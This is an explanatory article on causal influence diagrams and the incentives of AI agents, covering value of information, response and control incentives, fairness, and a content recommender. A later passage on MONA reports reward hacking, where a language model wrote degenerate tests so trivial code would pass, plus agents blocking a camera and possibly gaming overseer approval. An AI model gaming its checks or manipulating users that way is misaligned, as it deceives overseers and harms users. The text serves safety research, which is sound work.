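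The soundness proof is short. Take a nonrequisite observation X, and fix the values c′ of the other observations and an option d. By d-separation, the expected downstream utility is the same for any two values x and x′ of X:

E[U_D | d, c′, x] = E[U_D | d, c′, x′]

An option that is best for one value of X is therefore best for all of them. Choosing one such option for each c′ gives a policy that ignores X and does as well as any policy that uses it. Utility nodes that are not downstream of the decision contribute the same amount under every policy, so they do not affect the argument.

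Everitt and colleagues use a further property of d-separation to remove several observations at once. If each of two observations is d-separated from the utility given the other, then the pair is also d-separated from the utility. Statistical independence doesn't guarantee this. For example, each of the two perfect lights is independent of correctness given the other, but together they are highly informative about it.

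Proving completeness requires a model in which a given requisite observation is material. We can illustrate the construction with the outage report. Every variable is +1 or −1, with D = +1 for shipping and D = −1 for holding. Outages S and correctness Y are independent fair coin flips. The test result is T = S · Y, so an outage (S = −1) reverses it. The utility is U = D · Y.

In this model, correct and faulty code pass the test equally often, so the test result alone gives no information about whether the code is correct. But S · T = S · S · Y = Y, so a system that sees both the test result and the outage report can choose D = S · T and score 1 every time. Without the outage report, every policy averages 0, so the report is material.

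The general proof extends this trick to a path with any number of colliders. The source nodes between the colliders each get an independent coin flip, +1 or −1. Each collider multiplies the two sources next to it and passes the product down to an observation, which shows whether those sources agree. X copies the first source, and the utility is D multiplied by the last. An agent that sees X can work out each source in turn and set D to match the last one. Without X, reversing the sign of every source would leave all the other observations unchanged, so the last source is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and no policy has an expected utility above 0.

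*Agent Incentives* proves that a graph with one decision D admits value of information for a variable X that is not a descendant of D if and only if X is requisite once the link X → D is added. No test that uses only the graph can rule out value of information in more cases. In 2024, Carey was still working towards a complete test for all diagrams with several decisions.

### Why dependence is not enough

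Completeness does not follow immediately from the theory of d-separation. A d-connected observation is statistically related to utility in at least one model, but an observation can be related to utility and still be useless.

An observation may change the spread of outcomes without changing their average. Suppose a label shows whether shipping will yield a utility of 3 for certain or a fifty-fifty chance of 0 or 6. The distribution of utility depends on the label, but the expected utility is 3 in both cases.

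An observation may change an option's expected utility without changing which option is best. Suppose shipping faulty code has a utility of −2 instead of −20. The test is as informative as before, but shipping after a fail now has a positive expected utility, because W(fail, ship) = 0.07 × 10 − 0.24 × 2 = 0.22. The best policy is to ship everything, which has an expected utility of 6.4 with or without the test.

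Nielsen and Jensen's early attempt at a completeness proof, in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (1999, reissued 2013), left out a step. They call an observation "required" if the optimal strategy depends on it in at least one model, and they infer that an observation is required if the probabilities of the variables that determine utility depend on it. Everitt and colleagues object that this dependence alone doesn't show that the observation can change expected utility. The coin-flip model shows that it can, because reversing the sign of the last source reverses which option is best.

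The 1999 criterion also contains a wording mistake. It conditions on everything the agent knows, including the observation being tested. Under a literal reading, no observation would ever count as useful, because an observation adds no information once it is known. Neither problem makes the conclusion wrong when there is only one decision. In their 2019 preprint, Everitt and colleagues still credited Nielsen and Jensen with a completeness proof, though they were unsure whether "required" and "requisite" meant the same thing.

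Two other groups independently reached the single-decision result in 2020. *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*, by Lee and Bareinboim, studies which variables an agent should act on and which it should observe. It proves that a set of actions and observations has no redundant members exactly when every action can affect the reward and every observation is d-connected to the reward given the action's other observations. When there are several actions, the paper's definition of redundancy compares policies while holding the rest of the agent's behaviour fixed, so it does not determine which observations the agent needs once it has optimised all its actions.

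In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2020, reissued 2022), Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim studied when a learner can match an expert who sees more than it does. In their example, a system learns to drive from drone footage that does not show the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver reacts to. In their numerical version, the driver always scores 1, while a learner that copies how often the driver accelerates in each recorded situation scores 0.5. No policy based on the recorded variables does better, because the missing tail light has the same effect as the missing source in the coin-flip model. They prove that the graph guarantees successful imitation exactly when some set of the learner's observations d-separates the expert's action from the reward in the graph without the arrows leaving the action.

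### What "admits value of information" means

A graph admits value of information for X if X has value of information in at least one model with that graph, even an artificial one like the coin-flip model. X may still be worth nothing with the actual system's numbers. The graph also doesn't show how much X is worth when it is useful. For example, the outage report and the test result are both requisite, but one is worth 0.1 and the other more than 4.

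Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion can overestimate incentives. They cite Christopher Meek's 1995 result that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models, and suggest that it could probably be adapted to incentives. The result cannot be adapted to materiality in the same form. D-connected variables are independent only when probabilities cancel exactly, but an observation is immaterial throughout any range of models in which it never changes the best option. In the code example, the test has no value whenever the penalty for shipping faulty code is less than about 2.9, and small changes to the probabilities do not alter that.

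When the agent doesn't observe X, positive value of information means that it would do better if it observed X, though it may have no way to learn X. In practice, according to the same paper, the agent may partly infer X from what it does observe, as when the fitness system estimates physical activity from a step count. If the diagram omits some of the agent's opportunities, the agent may also find a way to observe X directly, like a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

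If the graph does not admit value of information for X, observing X cannot increase the maximum expected utility under any choice of probabilities and utilities, provided that the graph leaves out no real dependencies. Some optimal policies may still depend on X, because several decisions can be equally good.

These results hold whether or not the arrows represent causes. We could replace Y → T with T → Y in the code example and recalculate the tables so that every probability stayed the same. The test would still be requisite and still worth 4.1, even though a causal reading of the new diagram would imply that changing a test result changes the code.

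## Causal diagrams and the incentives of an optimal policy

Whether an agent has reason to influence a variable depends on what causes what, and an influence diagram can get the causes wrong while correctly predicting the results of every policy. Suppose a system chooses D, which is 1 for shipping code and 0 for holding it, and a counter W copies the choice, so that W = D. The system's utility might be U = W + D, with one point for shipping and one for each unit on the counter. Or it might be U = 2D, in which case the counter has no effect on utility. Either way, shipping gives W = 1 and U = 2, and holding makes both 0. Because the two models produce the same outcomes under every policy, we couldn't tell from any record of the system's choices and scores which one is correct.

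The difference appears when someone interferes with the counter. If the counter jams at 0, a system that ships scores 1 when utility is W + D, but still scores 2 when utility is 2D. A system that could wind the counter up to 5 would gain from doing so only when utility is W + D.

Everitt and colleagues use this pair of models in *Agent Incentives* to show that a diagram for analysing incentives must include the arrow W → U whenever W affects utility, although an ordinary influence diagram can omit it. According to Carey, ordinary influence diagrams contain some causal information, because anything that changes with the policy must be an effect of the decision. But they do not specify what would happen if something other than the agent set W. Even the definitions of a causal influence diagram that David Heckerman and Ross Shachter proposed in the 1990s allow a diagram without the arrow W →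 U for both models. AI safety researchers use the term more strictly, requiring every arrow except an information link to run from a cause to its direct effect.

### Interventions and structural models

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces whatever normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism in the model unchanged.

Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. In the original code example, seeing a pass raises the chance that the code is correct from 70% to 91%. If someone rigs the test to always report a pass, the chance stays at 70%, because rigging the test does not repair the code. A system that keeps following "ship if pass" then ships everything, and its expected utility drops from 5.1 to 1. A soft intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with another one instead of a constant, as when the team installs a more accurate test.

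Probability tables and a causal graph are enough to calculate the effects of interventions. They are not enough to calculate what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. For that, safety researchers use a structural causal influence model, an idea that Everitt and colleagues credit to the statistician A. P. Dawid. It replaces each table with a function and a private source of noise. For the code example, the noise can be two independent rolls of a ten-sided die, ε_Y and ε_T:

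- Y is "correct" if ε_Y is 7 or less, and "faulty" otherwise.
- T is "pass" if the code is correct and ε_T is 9 or less, or if the code is faulty and ε_T is 2 or less.
- U is the utility of the combination of Y and D.

The model has no function for D. Once the agent's policy supplies one, the dice rolls determine every variable. If ε_Y is 3 and ε_T is 5, the code is correct and passes, so a system following "ship if pass" ships it. To find out what the system would have done with faulty code, we keep the same rolls and change only Y. With faulty code, an ε_T of 5 is a fail, so the system would have held the code back.

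The functions contain information that the tables lack, as with the two ways of writing a policy. Suppose faulty code passed on rolls of 9 and 10 instead of 1 and 2. It would still pass 20% of the time, and every intervention on a single variable would have the same effects as before. But the two functions differ on whether a piece of faulty code that passed would also have passed had it been correct. If faulty code passes on a 1 or 2, it certainly would have, because correct code also passes on those rolls. If faulty code passes on a 9 or 10, the chance is only 50%, because correct code fails on a 10. No experiment can determine which function is right, since nobody can run the test on the same code, with the same noise, in both its correct and its faulty state.

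### Following an effect along one route

To find out whether an agent gains from its decision's effect on a particular variable, one has to separate that effect from the decision's other effects. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects test results directly, and indirectly by changing how many students attend. To isolate the effect of attendance, one can suppose that the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been with the lecture online. Any change in test scores then comes only from the change in attendance.

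This is a nested counterfactual, written U_{X_d} when the outcome is utility and the route runs through X. One calculates it in two steps, with the same noise in both:

1. Set the decision to d and note the value that X takes.
2. Let the agent follow its own policy, but force X to the value from step 1, and read off the utility.

With W = D, the optimal decision is to ship. Setting D to 0 in step 1 gives W = 0. In step 2 the system ships but the counter reads 0, so its utility is 1 if U = W + D and 2 if U = 2D. It normally gets 2, so the nested counterfactual shows a loss exactly when utility depends on the counter. Everitt and colleagues, in their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, explain the same idea with two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way.

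### Response incentives

A response incentive on X, as defined earlier, means that for every optimal policy there is some value x and some setting ε of the noise for which

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

D_x is the decision the system would make after the intervention do(X = x). The policy stays fixed, so the agent cannot learn that someone has intervened.

X can have a response incentive exactly when the minimal reduction, the diagram without its nonrequisite information links, contains a directed path from X to D. A directed path follows every arrow forwards. In the code example, Y → T → D is such a path, so the correctness of the code can have a response incentive even though the system never observes it. Reversing the arrow between Y and T would not affect the value of the test, but it would remove the response incentive on correctness, because changing the code would no longer change anything the system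 observes.

The proof that the test never wrongly rules out a response incentive relies on the result that some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. If no directed path runs from X to any of these observations, intervening on X cannot change that policy's decision, so at least one optimal policy does not respond to X.

For the other direction, Everitt and colleagues construct a model for any graph that contains such a path. They extend the coin-flip model of the last section, where the agent has to combine several observations to match a hidden value of +1 or −1. The variable X is normally 1, and it multiplies the signal on its way to the agent. Setting X to 0 removes the signal. The decision then no longer tracks the hidden value, so it must differ from the original decision for some outcomes of the coin flips.

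A response incentive requires both a reason and a way to respond. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken. Altitude still has value of information, because the pilot would fly better if they knew it. But it has no response incentive, because a change in altitude cannot affect the pilot's decisions.

Whether a response incentive is good or bad depends on the variable. Designers want a response incentive for shutdown instructions, because a system should respond to them. However, the incentive does not guarantee the right response, since a system that works faster whenever it is told to stop is also responding to the instruction.

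### Race and gender in the grade predictor

In the grade predictor from the last section, high school is a requisite observation but gender is not. The minimal reduction therefore removes the link from gender to the predicted grade and keeps the directed path Race → High school → Predicted grade. As a result, the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

Everitt and colleagues connect this to counterfactual fairness, a criterion that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A, such as race, if

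P(D_{a′} = d | c, a) = P(D = d | c, a)

for every decision d, every context c and every pair of values a and a′. Take an applicant with attribute a about whom the system has observed c. The equation requires that the system would have been just as likely to make the same decision if the applicant's attribute had been a′, with everything that follows from the change taken into account. An applicant of a different race might have gone to a different school and received a different predicted grade, in which case the predictor is unfair by this standard.

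They prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. This is a stronger result than showing that an optimal policy could be unfair. A predictor that sees applicants' gender could treat them differently because of it, but doing so would not improve its predictions. If knowing an applicant's school improves prediction, however, the predictor can't reach the highest accuracy without being unfair with respect to race.

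The university can remove the response incentive by hiding the high school from the predictor. Race, which had no value of information before the change, can then gain it, as in the last section, but the predictor no longer has any way to respond to race. Someone who checked only for value of information would therefore have approved the unfair design and objected to the fair one. The concern about the new design is still legitimate, because the predictor might gain access to race through an unexpected correlation with its other inputs.

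Without the high school, the predictor in this small example has only gender to go on, which is useless here, so it can do no better than give everyone the same grade. Whether this loss of accuracy is justified depends on whether the route through high school is really unfair, and counterfactual fairness treats all routes alike. Carey describes an objection by Silvia Chiappa, based on admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they more often applied to departments with low admission rates. Chiappa argued that the college was not being unfair, since applicants chose their departments freely. Path-specific fairness allows for this by having people judge which routes in the diagram are objectionable and counting only the effects along those routes.

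### Value of control

A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how X behaves:

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g]

Here g is a soft intervention, a new function for X with the same inputs as the old one. The agent picks both its policy and g.

In the code example, the best policy scores 5.1. If the system could also make all code correct, it would ship everything and score 10, so control of Y is worth 4.9. Control of T is worth 1.9, because the system would do best to make the test perfectly accurate, which raises the score to 7. It would gain nothing by rigging the test to report a pass, since its utility depends on the code and not on the test. An agent can therefore value control of its information without having an incentive to falsify that information.

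The graph admits positive value of control for X if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. For Y the path is Y → U, and for T it is T → D → U. The dashboard light from the last section, which repeats the test result, has a directed path to utility only through its information link. That link is nonrequisite, so controlling the light has no value. The proof again uses a policy that ignores nonrequisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to a utility node, changing X's function under such a policy does not affect the agent's utility.

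Value of control identifies what an agent would influence if it could, which is often far more than it can. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring it about. The 2019 work on causal influence diagrams called positive value of control an "intervention incentive". Carey and colleagues replaced that concept because they wanted one limited to what an agent can actually affect.

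### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive exists for X if, under every optimal policy π*, the decision can affect expected utility by way of X:

E_π*[U_{X_d} | c] ≠ E_π*[U | c]

for some context c that occurs with positive probability and some alternative option d. The left side is the expected utility if the agent carries on as it would have, except that X takes the value it would have had under d.

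The graphical test is whether a directed path runs from the decision D through X to utility U, possibly with other variables in between. If there is no path from D to X, then X takes the same value under every option, and the two sides are equal. If there is no path from X to U, forcing X to a new value does not change utility. If the full path exists, one can build a model in which every variable along it copies the decision and utility equals the last copy. The optimal decision is then 1, which yields utility 1, while forcing X to the value it would have had under decision 0 yields utility 0. The test does not need the minimal reduction, because a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it without creating a cycle.

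In the original code example, no variable lies between D and U, so the system has no instrumental reason to influence anything. In the counter example, W has an instrumental control incentive when U = W + D but not when U = 2D. *Agent Incentives* says that W also has positive value of control when U = W + D, but this holds only if the counter can go above 1. If the counter can only read 0 or 1, a system that ships has already raised it to its maximum, so direct control would add no utility. A variable can therefore have an instrumental control incentive even when the agent already influences it as much as possible.

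Instrumental control incentives exclude side effects. Every optimal policy might heat up the server room, but if temperature has no path to utility, there is no instrumental control incentive on temperature. Carey's impact incentives, defined earlier by comparison with a baseline policy, cover such cases. A graph admits an impact incentive on X whenever X and some utility node both descend from the decision, even if X is not on a path from the decision to utility.

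An instrumental control incentive is different from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in terms of why the agent chose its policy. In Carey's version of the test, an agent intends to influence X if guaranteeing the agent's actual effect on X would make some worse policy at least as good as the one it chose. When U = W + D, guaranteeing that the counter reads 1 would raise the score for holding from 0 to 1, still below the score of 2 for shipping. The system therefore has a reason to ship apart from the counter, and by this test it does not ship in order to raise the counter. The graphical test is the same for both concepts, so a graph that rules out an instrumental control incentive also rules out an intention to influence the variable.

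### The content recommender

The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a user. Its utility is the number of clicks. The designers want it to suit the user's interests, but they don't want it to show polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable. The diagram has these arrows:

- Original opinions → Model of opinions → Posts
- Original opinions → Influenced opinions → Clicks
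- Posts → Influenced opinions
- Posts → Clicks

The choice of posts is the decision. The algorithm observes only a model of the user's original opinions. All the links are requisite, so the minimal reduction is the same as the diagram. The three tests then give the following results:

| Variable | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
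| Model of opinions | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Influenced opinions | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Clicks | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |

The algorithm cannot change what the user believed before it showed them any posts, so the original opinions have no instrumental control incentive. The influenced opinions lie on the path Posts → Influenced opinions → Clicks, so the algorithm may have an incentive to change them.

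Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the algorithm chooses between a political and an apolitical feed, and that a political feed polarises the user. The click rates are:

| | Opinions unchanged | Opinions polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical feed | 50% | 30% |
| Political feed | 40% | 70% |

An apolitical feed leaves the user's opinions unchanged and gets clicks 50% of the time. A political feed polarises the user and gets clicks 70% of the time, so the optimal policy is to show the political feed. If the user saw the political feed but kept the opinions they would have had after the apolitical one, the click rate would be 40%. The 30-point difference is the part of the algorithm's click rate that depends on changing the user's opinions.

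Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user, instead of for actual clicks. The new utility node has arrows from the posts and from the model of opinions, but none from the influenced opinions, so the path from posts to influenced opinions no longer leads to the algorithm's reward. In the example, the predicted click rate is 40% for the political feed and 50% for the apolitical feed, so the optimal policy switches to the apolitical feed. The algorithm still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it continues to choose posts that the user would like.

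### What the redesign requires

Deleting an arrow from the diagram requires changing the real system to match. The click predictor must predict what users would have clicked with their original opinions. Ordinary click records come from users who have already read other posts, so a model trained on them may include the effects of those posts on the users' opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on how many clicks each post would receive if it were offered individually. The predictor must also stay separate from the recommender. If developers kept retraining it on users whom the recommender had polarised, posts would again affect reward through users' opinions.

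Carey presents a version of the redesign that rewards "hypothetical clicks", the clicks a user would give after seeing posts that don't change their opinions. Nobody can observe these clicks, because real users click according to their actual opinions. Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under certain assumptions, one can infer them from gradual shifts in users' behaviour over long series of interactions.

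Even with a perfect predictor, the redesign removes only the incentive to change the user's opinions. Suppose the original user would click on political posts 60% of the time instead of 40%. The redesigned algorithm would then show the political feed because the user already likes it, and would polarise the user as a side effect.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, address this problem with a general method. They call a part of the environment, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Their method scores each action as if the delicate variables had the values they would have taken after a default action. An agent trained this way has no instrumental control incentive on those variables, but it may still change them. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate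 variables are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to harm them. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs are fairly stable in this sense, and say that proving stability is an open problem.

A designer who worries about side effects can instead add a penalty for moving opinions away from a baseline. The penalty adds an arrow to the diagram from opinions to utility, so it creates an instrumental control incentive, whereas the path-specific method removes one. The agent then has reason to hold the user's opinions in place, even against influences unrelated to the agent. Carey considers this appropriate when, for example, a platform wants its recommender to counteract content creators who push users towards extremism, and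 inappropriate when users should be free to discover new interests.

### Incentives that a graph cannot settle

As with value of information, a graph can admit an incentive that the actual system may not have. According to Carey, it is unknown how often such incentives exist. Their strength depends on the numbers. If polarised users clicked on political posts 51% of the time, the algorithm would still polarise users, but the gain would be one percentage point instead of 20.

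An instrumental control incentive also does not show how the agent will try to influence a variable. Suppose polarised users clicked on political posts only 45% of the time. The optimal feed would then be apolitical, with a click rate of 50%. Influenced opinions would still have an instrumental control incentive, because polarising the user while showing apolitical posts would lower the click rate to 30%, but the incentive would be to leave the user's opinions alone. Predicting whether a recommender will manipulate its users therefore requires knowing the click rates.

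Carey describes three situations in which the graphical tests are of little use. The analyst may know too little to draw the arrows, or may have enough experimental data to calculate properties such as fairness directly. The causal relationships may also change with circumstances, so that no single graph is right.

Even with the right variables and arrows, a modeller still has to decide what counts as the agent. Carey illustrates this with Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. One can model the whole learner as an agent that maximises reward. The action then affects the next state of the environment, which affects reward, so the next state can have an instrumental control incentive. One can also model only the part that picks the action as an agent whose utility is the estimate itself. The estimate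 depends only on the current state and the action, so the next state is not on a path from the action to utility, and any effect on it counts as a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same system with the same behaviour. An absence of instrumental control incentives is therefore reassuring only if the choice of decision and utility nodes fits how the system was shaped. In the Q-learning example, training has tuned the estimates to predict real reward, so the system may influence its environment as effectively as if it had the incentive.

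The strength of an incentive is also hard to measure. All three of Carey's incentive concepts, including impact incentives, compare what happens to the same case under two sets of conditions. An instrumental control incentive even combines the two, as when a user sees a political feed but has the opinions that an apolitical feed would have produced. Statisticians call such quantities cross-world. No experiment can produce both conditions at once, so data alone cannot identify these quantities, although data can often place bounds on them. The 40% in the click-rate table has a definite meaning only because the example treats opinions as something that could be set separately from the feed. The graphical tests are unaffected because they need no data. Carey concludes that researchers will have to assume that certain influences are independent or find new definitions that are easier to test.

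Carey cautions that designers may not be able to read the missing information from the AI system itself. Richens and Everitt's work on regret implies that a sufficiently adaptable agent has learned a causal model, but real systems do not adapt to every possible change, so they may lack one. Where they have one, it may be spread over millions of weights in a form that designers cannot read. Richens and Everitt's result also concerns the effects of interventions, so it gives no reason to expect that an agent has learned the answers to cross-world questions.

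### Practical use

By June 2024, five years after the first DeepMind paper on the subject, Carey could cite only a few attempts to apply these concepts to working systems. Farquhar and colleagues reduced the rate at which a simulated recommender changed its users' preferences. Another group devised a behavioural counterpart of instrumental control incentives and applied it to large language models. The rest were mainly proposals, such as using the concepts to measure manipulation or conduct safety audits. Carey's main explanation was that the methods need causal knowledge. Most advanced AI systems did not use explicit causal models, and data on how users' preferences develop can be expensive to collect.

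The most substantial application since then is MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where a system takes several actions that together earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action can earn reward through later events. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be. The overseer may consider long-term effects when predicting this usefulness, but may not use the action's actual consequences.

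In the diagram for MONA, no path leads from later states or rewards to the utility that the current action maximises. The paper uses the path test to show that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on these later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has one on all of them. Much like the recommender's redesign, MONA replaces an outcome that the agent could manipulate with a prediction made in advance.

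The researchers then trained agents to see whether they behaved accordingly. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for tests that were valid and correct, but nobody checked whether they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that trivial code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote much better code. Ordinary training also produced multi-step hacks in a simulated loan-approval task and in a simple grid world where the agent could block a camera, and MONA prevented them. Hacking could return when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes, as expected, because this dependence opens a path in the causal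 diagram.

The diagram also shows that under MONA the agent still has an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's approval, so it may try to make a single action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues add that removing an incentive from training does not guarantee the behaviour of the trained model, which may have acquired a tendency to exploit its rewards in some other way. They thought the method's drawbacks outweighed its benefits for the systems of early 2025, because it also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseers do not understand.

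Most later work has used the diagrams for theory, as in the 2026 impossibility results by Friedl and colleagues, discussed in the section on optimal policies. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, calls the approach descriptive because it starts from a given causal graph and derives the incentives a system already has. Su's method instead installs an incentive, such as a larger computing budget for an agent that has performed well, and measures whether behaviour changes. In an experiment with two language models and 60 tasks, incentives stated only in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Changing the computing resources the models actually received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%.

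## Treating a sequence of actions as one decision

A system that only decides whether to ship code makes one decision, but an agent that maintains a codebase for a week makes thousands, and each one changes the situation it faces next. A modeller can still draw the agent's problem with a single decision node. The node can represent the choice of a whole policy, or one action with the rules for all the others fixed. Both methods give correct expected utilities, but they leave out some of the information needed to analyse incentives.

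### A Markov decision process in one node

The standard model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent sees the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities for the new state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The agent maximises its expected total discounted reward:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

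The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose an agent maintains a codebase that is either tidy or messy:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | Careful fix | 2 | Tidy |
| Tidy | Quick fix | 3 | Messy |
| Messy | Quick fix | 1 | Messy |
| Messy | Clean up | −2 | Tidy |

A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step. With two states and two actions in each, there are four deterministic stationary policies. If γ is 0.9, an agent that starts with a tidy codebase and always makes careful fixes gets 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. The totals for all four policies are:

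| When tidy | When messy | Total from tidy | Total from messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful fix | Clean up | 20 | 16 |
| Careful fix | Quick fix | 20 | 10 |
| Quick fix | Quick fix | 12 | 10 |
| Quick fix | Clean up | 6.3 | 3.7 |

As Richens and Everitt note, one can turn such a process into a one-decision diagram by making the choice of policy the decision and the total discounted reward the utility. Here the decision node has four options, and the utility node has two parents, the chosen policy and the starting state. The eight totals in the table are the utilities. The diagram needs no separate nodes for later states, actions and rewards because the totals already account for them.

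The price is a very large number of options. A process with ten states and four actions already has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic stationary policies, and one with twenty states has about 1.1 trillion. Practical algorithms avoid listing them by working out the best action state by state:

V(s) = max_a [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)]

V(s) is the highest expected total the agent can get from state s onwards. In the example, V(tidy) is 20 and V(messy) is 16. A quick fix to a messy codebase yields 1 + 0.9 × 16 = 15.4 if the agent acts optimally afterwards, so cleaning up is slightly better.

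### Fixing the other decisions

The alternative is to keep a single action as the decision and turn the others into chance nodes that follow fixed rules. The best action then depends on which rules the modeller fixes. Suppose the codebase is messy now, and the agent will later make careful fixes when the codebase is tidy and quick fixes when it is messy. Cleaning up is worth −2 + 0.9 × 20 = 16, and a quick fix is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the agent will later make only quick fixes, cleaning up is worth −2 + 0.9 × 12 = 8.8, and a quick fix, still worth 10, is better.

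Incentives depend on the fixed rules too. In Carey's example, an agent sets the two dials of a lock, one after the other, and the combination is 9-9. If it has set the first dial to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second, because only a 9 there opens the lock. If it has set the first dial to 8, it has no such incentive, because no setting of the second dial opens the lock. The agent therefore has the incentive under every optimal policy, but not under every policy.

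Carey defines four versions of each incentive for a chosen decision. The incentive must hold for all optimal policies, some optimal policy, all policies or, in the weakest version, some policy. The analyst can turn the other decisions into chance nodes and then apply the one-decision graphical test. If the test rules out the incentive, it rules out all four versions. If it doesn't, the analyst still has to find out how the agent behaves at the other decisions.

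### What folding hides

Choosing a whole policy at once, or folding, avoids the question of which rules to fix, but it removes the decisions at which the agent would respond to new information. For example, suppose the code-shipping system can withdraw code after shipping it. Users always complain about faulty code, and they complain about correct code 20% of the time. Withdrawing shipped code brings the total utility to −1, whether or not the code was correct. As before, correct code that stays up is worth 10, faulty code that stays up is worth −20, and holding is worth 0.

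Suppose that when the system decides whether to withdraw the code, it knows the test result, whether the code shipped and whether anyone complained. Leaving the code up is better than withdrawing it if the code is more than 63% likely to be correct. If the code passed its test and drew a complaint, the probability that it is correct is 0.126 / 0.186, or 68%, so the system should leave it up. If the code failed its test and drew a complaint, the probability is under 6%, so the system should withdraw it.

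When the system can withdraw code after seeing complaints, shipping code that failed the test adds 0.07 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.07 × 0.2 × 1 − 0.24 × 1 = 0.306 to expected utility. The best policy is to ship everything, which gives an expected utility of 5.406. If the system could not see complaints, it would do best to ship only code that passes, which gives 5.1, so seeing complaints is worth 0.306. Since the system now ships whatever the test result, the result is useful only for deciding whether to withdraw the code.

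In a folded diagram, the only decision is the choice of a complete plan for shipping and withdrawing. Whether users complain depends on that plan, so the complaint is a descendant of the decision. An arrow from the complaint to the decision would therefore create a cycle, so the complaint's value of information is undefined.

For the same reason, no directed path can lead from complaints to the decision. The graphical test would rule out a response incentive on complaints, even though under the optimal plan the system withdraws code because of them. The same would happen with an instruction to stop that arrives halfway through a task. The folded diagram gives the right score and the right plan, but an analyst can't use it to find what the agent responds to at a given step.

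### Perfect recall and limited memory

Keeping a separate node for each decision raises the question of what the agent remembers. The agent had perfect recall at the withdrawal decision above, since it knew its earlier decision and everything it had observed when making that decision. Most algorithms for influence diagrams require this assumption, often called "no-forgetting", along with a fixed order of decisions.

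Perfect recall can make policies very large. By its tenth action, an agent in a process with ten states and four actions has seen ten states and taken nine actions, so its policy must cover 10¹⁰ × 4⁹, or about 2.6 quadrillion, possible contexts. *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) describes two ways to avoid this growth. The modeller can let the agent observe something that makes its history irrelevant, as the current state does in a Markov decision process, though this may mean assuming the agent sees things it can't. Or the modeller can delete arrows from the diagram so that the agent forgets some of its history.

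A limited-memory influence diagram has an information link for each thing the agent remembers, and the agent forgets anything without a link. Khaled and Hansen (2013), in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*, describe limited memory as a way to trade the quality of a strategy against the difficulty of finding it. But Mauá and colleagues point out that forgetting can also make the best strategy harder to find, because the usual method of solving one decision at a time may no longer work.

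The shipping system shows why. Suppose that when it decides whether to withdraw code, it knows only whether there was a complaint. If the system ships only code that passed, a complaint leaves a 68% chance that the code is correct, and it should leave the code up. If it ships everything, a complaint leaves a 32% chance, and it should withdraw the code. The right response to a complaint now depends on the shipping rule:

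| | Ignore complaints | Withdraw after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Ship if pass | 5.1 | 4.854 |
| Always ship | 1 | 5.16 |

The best forgetful policy, which is to ship everything and withdraw whatever draws a complaint, scores 5.16. Remembering the test result adds the remaining 0.246 (5.406 − 5.16).

### Solubility

An influence diagram is soluble if its decisions can be put in an order such that one can optimise each rule without knowing the rules at earlier decisions. To test for this, one gives every decision D_i an extra parent Π_i, which stands for the rule the agent uses there. The diagram is soluble if, for every decision D_i and every earlier decision D_j:

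Π_j ⊥ U_{D_i} | {D_i} ∪ Pa(D_i)

In words, given what the agent observes and chooses at D_i, knowing the earlier rule gives no further information about the downstream utility.

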